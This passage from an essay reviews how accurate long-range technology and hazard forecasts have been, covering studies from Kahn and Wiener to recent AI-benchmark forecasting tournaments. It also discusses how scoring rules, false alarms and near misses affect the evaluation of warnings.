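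Judges rated about 45 of the 100 forecasts from 1967 as correct. They gave their best ratings to forecasts such as the widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because people in 1967 could already see a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost.

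Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that a responsible person could call each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident. They may have meant only that each one was fairly likely, but he thinks they were overconfident on that reading too.

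### Why one study found 14 per cent and another 76

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to about 300 forecasts. The event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts.

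The team examined nine features of the forecasts and found that only two, the time horizon and the forecasting method, affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Experts were better at naming things that did happen but worse at dating them. In an extension of the project that checked 1,055 forecasts, trend-based and short-range forecasts again did best, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

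Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found that forecasts looking at least 20 years ahead were much more accurate. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed by 2020 as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use, with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76. Information technologies such as sensors averaged 0.87, while physical ones such as guns and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar divide.

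Part of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from the scoring rules. Suppose an analyst predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain missile by 2020, and they got it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as correct, because they accepted anything that existed by 2020. The 2013 rule would count it as wrong, because the missile had to appear between 2013 and 2027.

Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements, which probably raised the score, and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which probably lowered it. When they counted a forecast as a success if it had merely pointed to a promising line of research, the success rate rose to 89 per cent. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which plans long-term research, so they had some reason to want long-range forecasts to look useful.

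The funder Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* and could check 435 of them. Trend-based forecasts again did better than expert opinion, but forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts. The scoring rule may partly explain this, since it allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a 30-year forecast.

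### A conservation scan after ten years

A horizon scan names issues instead of dated events, so reviewers need a looser scoring rule. In 2009 a group of conservation specialists chose 15 little-known issues that might affect biodiversity. In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues traced these issues through scientific papers and the news. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

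By this count, 11 of the 15 issues (73 per cent) had at least a moderate effect. This is encouraging because the scan resembles a hazard list more than a list of inventions does. But the group was reviewing its own scan, and news coverage can show that people are discussing an issue without showing that it does damage. Synthetic meat, for example, might even help wildlife. Fifteen issues are also too few to show why some choices were better than others.

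### AI forecasts

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in these threats or superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They gave probabilities, so the institute could check how likely they had thought the actual outcomes were. Four of the 38 questions that have been settled concerned scores or prizes for AI:

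| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would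 continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of newer AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI models reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

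Todd chose which forecasts to review, and others have held up better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey that asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, and found their expectations "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, almost exactly the result. The largest error in that survey was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters more than one about mathematics would, because hacking skill is much more directly hazardous.

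### From ability to harm

A benchmark gives a score on a known date, but an ability causes harm only if the defences fail and either someone misuses it or the system goes wrong. Forecasters can therefore misjudge an ability and still predict its effects. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the models but correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

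In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters made predictions about both AI's abilities and the harm they could cause. Most of the experts had thought AI would not reach a critical level of ability in biology until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The two groups also judged that recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely, a forecast that will be very hard to score.

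If the annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 95 to 78 per cent. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be likely whether or not the experts were right.

Hazard lists also seldom give dates. If long nanotubes can cause cancer but every factory keeps them out of the air, a reviewer who counts only illnesses would wrongly score the warning as false.

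### Counting false alarms

Most of the hit rates above are the share of forecasts that came true. They leave out important developments that nobody forecast, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious limitation of their own study. The comparison of AI companies' early hazard lists with eight later developments counted what the lists missed but not their false alarms, so a company could get a perfect score by listing every danger it could think of.

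Suppose that a new technology produces ten serious hazards over 20 years, and that three groups wrote lists at the start:

| List | Hazards named | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of real hazards found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 30% | 75% |
| Medium | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| Long | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 | 100% | 5% |

The best list depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one penalty point and a miss as ten, the short list totals 71 points, the medium list 46 and the long list 190, so the medium list is best. If a miss counts as 100 points, the totals are 701, 406 and 190, and the long list is best. This is a good argument for long lists when the harm could be catastrophic and checking a warning takes little time or money.

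But the long list is only worth having if people investigate all 200 entries or have a good way to decide which to check first. If they have time for 20 and choose them at random, they will find one real hazard on average, fewer than either of the other groups found.

### When people heed a warning

In *Better Forecasts*, Vanston points out that the best forecasts often don't come true because decision makers act to prevent what they predict. He would judge a forecast by how much it improves decisions. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also treats accuracy as desirable but not always necessary. Judging forecasts by their effect on decisions is convenient for people who sell them, as Vanston's company does. A false warning can also change decisions, so reviewers still need evidence that the danger was real.

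Near misses can provide some evidence about whether a forecast of a rare accident was right. Suppose engineers warn that a relief valve will stick open once in every 100 years of reactor operation, and that one time in 20 the operators will respond wrongly and melt the core. If the warning is right and 50 reactors run for ten years, there will be an average of five stuck valves and 0.25 meltdowns. The absence of a meltdown would be only weak evidence against the warning, since there would be a 78 per cent chance of that even if the warning were right. But the chance of no stuck valves would be less than 1 per cent, so their absence would count strongly against it.

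Better training might prevent the meltdown without changing how often valves stick, so engineers can keep testing that part of the warning after the industry has acted on it. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a near miss of this kind. Engineers should define near misses in advance, because after an accident almost any earlier fault can look like a sign.

Experiments can show what would happen without a safeguard. Toxicologists put nanotubes into mice while factories protected their workers, and AI companies test some models after training them not to refuse harmful requests. Removing a safeguard in practice can also be informative, as it was when laboratories began to grow recombinant E. coli K-12 on open benches.

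A decision to act on a warning is weaker evidence that the warning was right, because it shows only that somebody believed it. Such decisions count for more when well-informed people give up something they wanted, as did the researchers who had hoped to build mirror bacteria. Even well-informed people can be wrong, though. Berg and his colleagues paused their own experiments in 1974 over a danger that later looked very unlikely.

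### Who chooses the forecasts and who marks them

Forecasters tend to score their own forecasts highly. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports that he and his colleagues scored theirs at about 67 per cent, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his. Albright's outside panel scored Kahn and Wiener's below 50 per cent. The comparison is loose because the forecasts were different, but it is a good reason to prefer outside judges. Even outside judges see only the forecasts that somebody has selected. Open Philanthropy chose the documents for the 2018 study partly for their analytical rigour, so the results may not apply to less careful forecasts.

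How a reviewer treats vague forecasts can matter even more. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 30 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are too vague to judge. Dropping the vague ones gives a hit rate of 50 per cent, counting them as wrong gives 30 per cent, and counting them as right gives 70 per cent. Omissions on this scale do happen. Mullins had to leave out 43 per cent of the forecasts that had seemed specific enough to check, mostly for lack of time or information.

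Hindsight makes vague forecasts look better. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Readers who know about the internet can see it in this description, but the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and that studies rarely compare their forecasts with those of a simple method. Without that comparison, a forecaster can score well by making easy predictions.

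### What hit rates say about rare catastrophes

These hit rates don't measure how likely a warning of catastrophe is to be right. Kahn and Wiener listed things they thought likely, while the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria said only that they could not rule out a disaster. An analyst who always predicts that next year will be free of catastrophe will nearly always be right, but will miss any catastrophe that happens. The Forecasting Research Institute says the "no change" rule did well in its tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

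The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Those who did best on the first 38 questions were not consistently more or less worried about the future than the others. The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk to trust.

The scored forecasts are more useful for deciding when to prepare. Experts' dates for distant events deserve little trust, especially where there is no measured trend to extend. AI abilities have recently arrived earlier than forecasters expected, so it would be sensible to have safeguards ready well before the median forecast date.

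Researchers can also score many rare risks together. If analysts give each of 100 independent events a 1 per cent chance of happening within ten years, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will happen. If the true chance is 5 per cent each, that falls to 0.6 per cent, so the combined results can expose a large error that no single event could. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scoring risk judgements made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, so expert knowledge can help with at least some rare dangers. But this approach needs many separate cases. It suits nuclear proliferation, which can be scored across nearly 200 countries, better than the release of mirror bacteria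 into the only biosphere there is.
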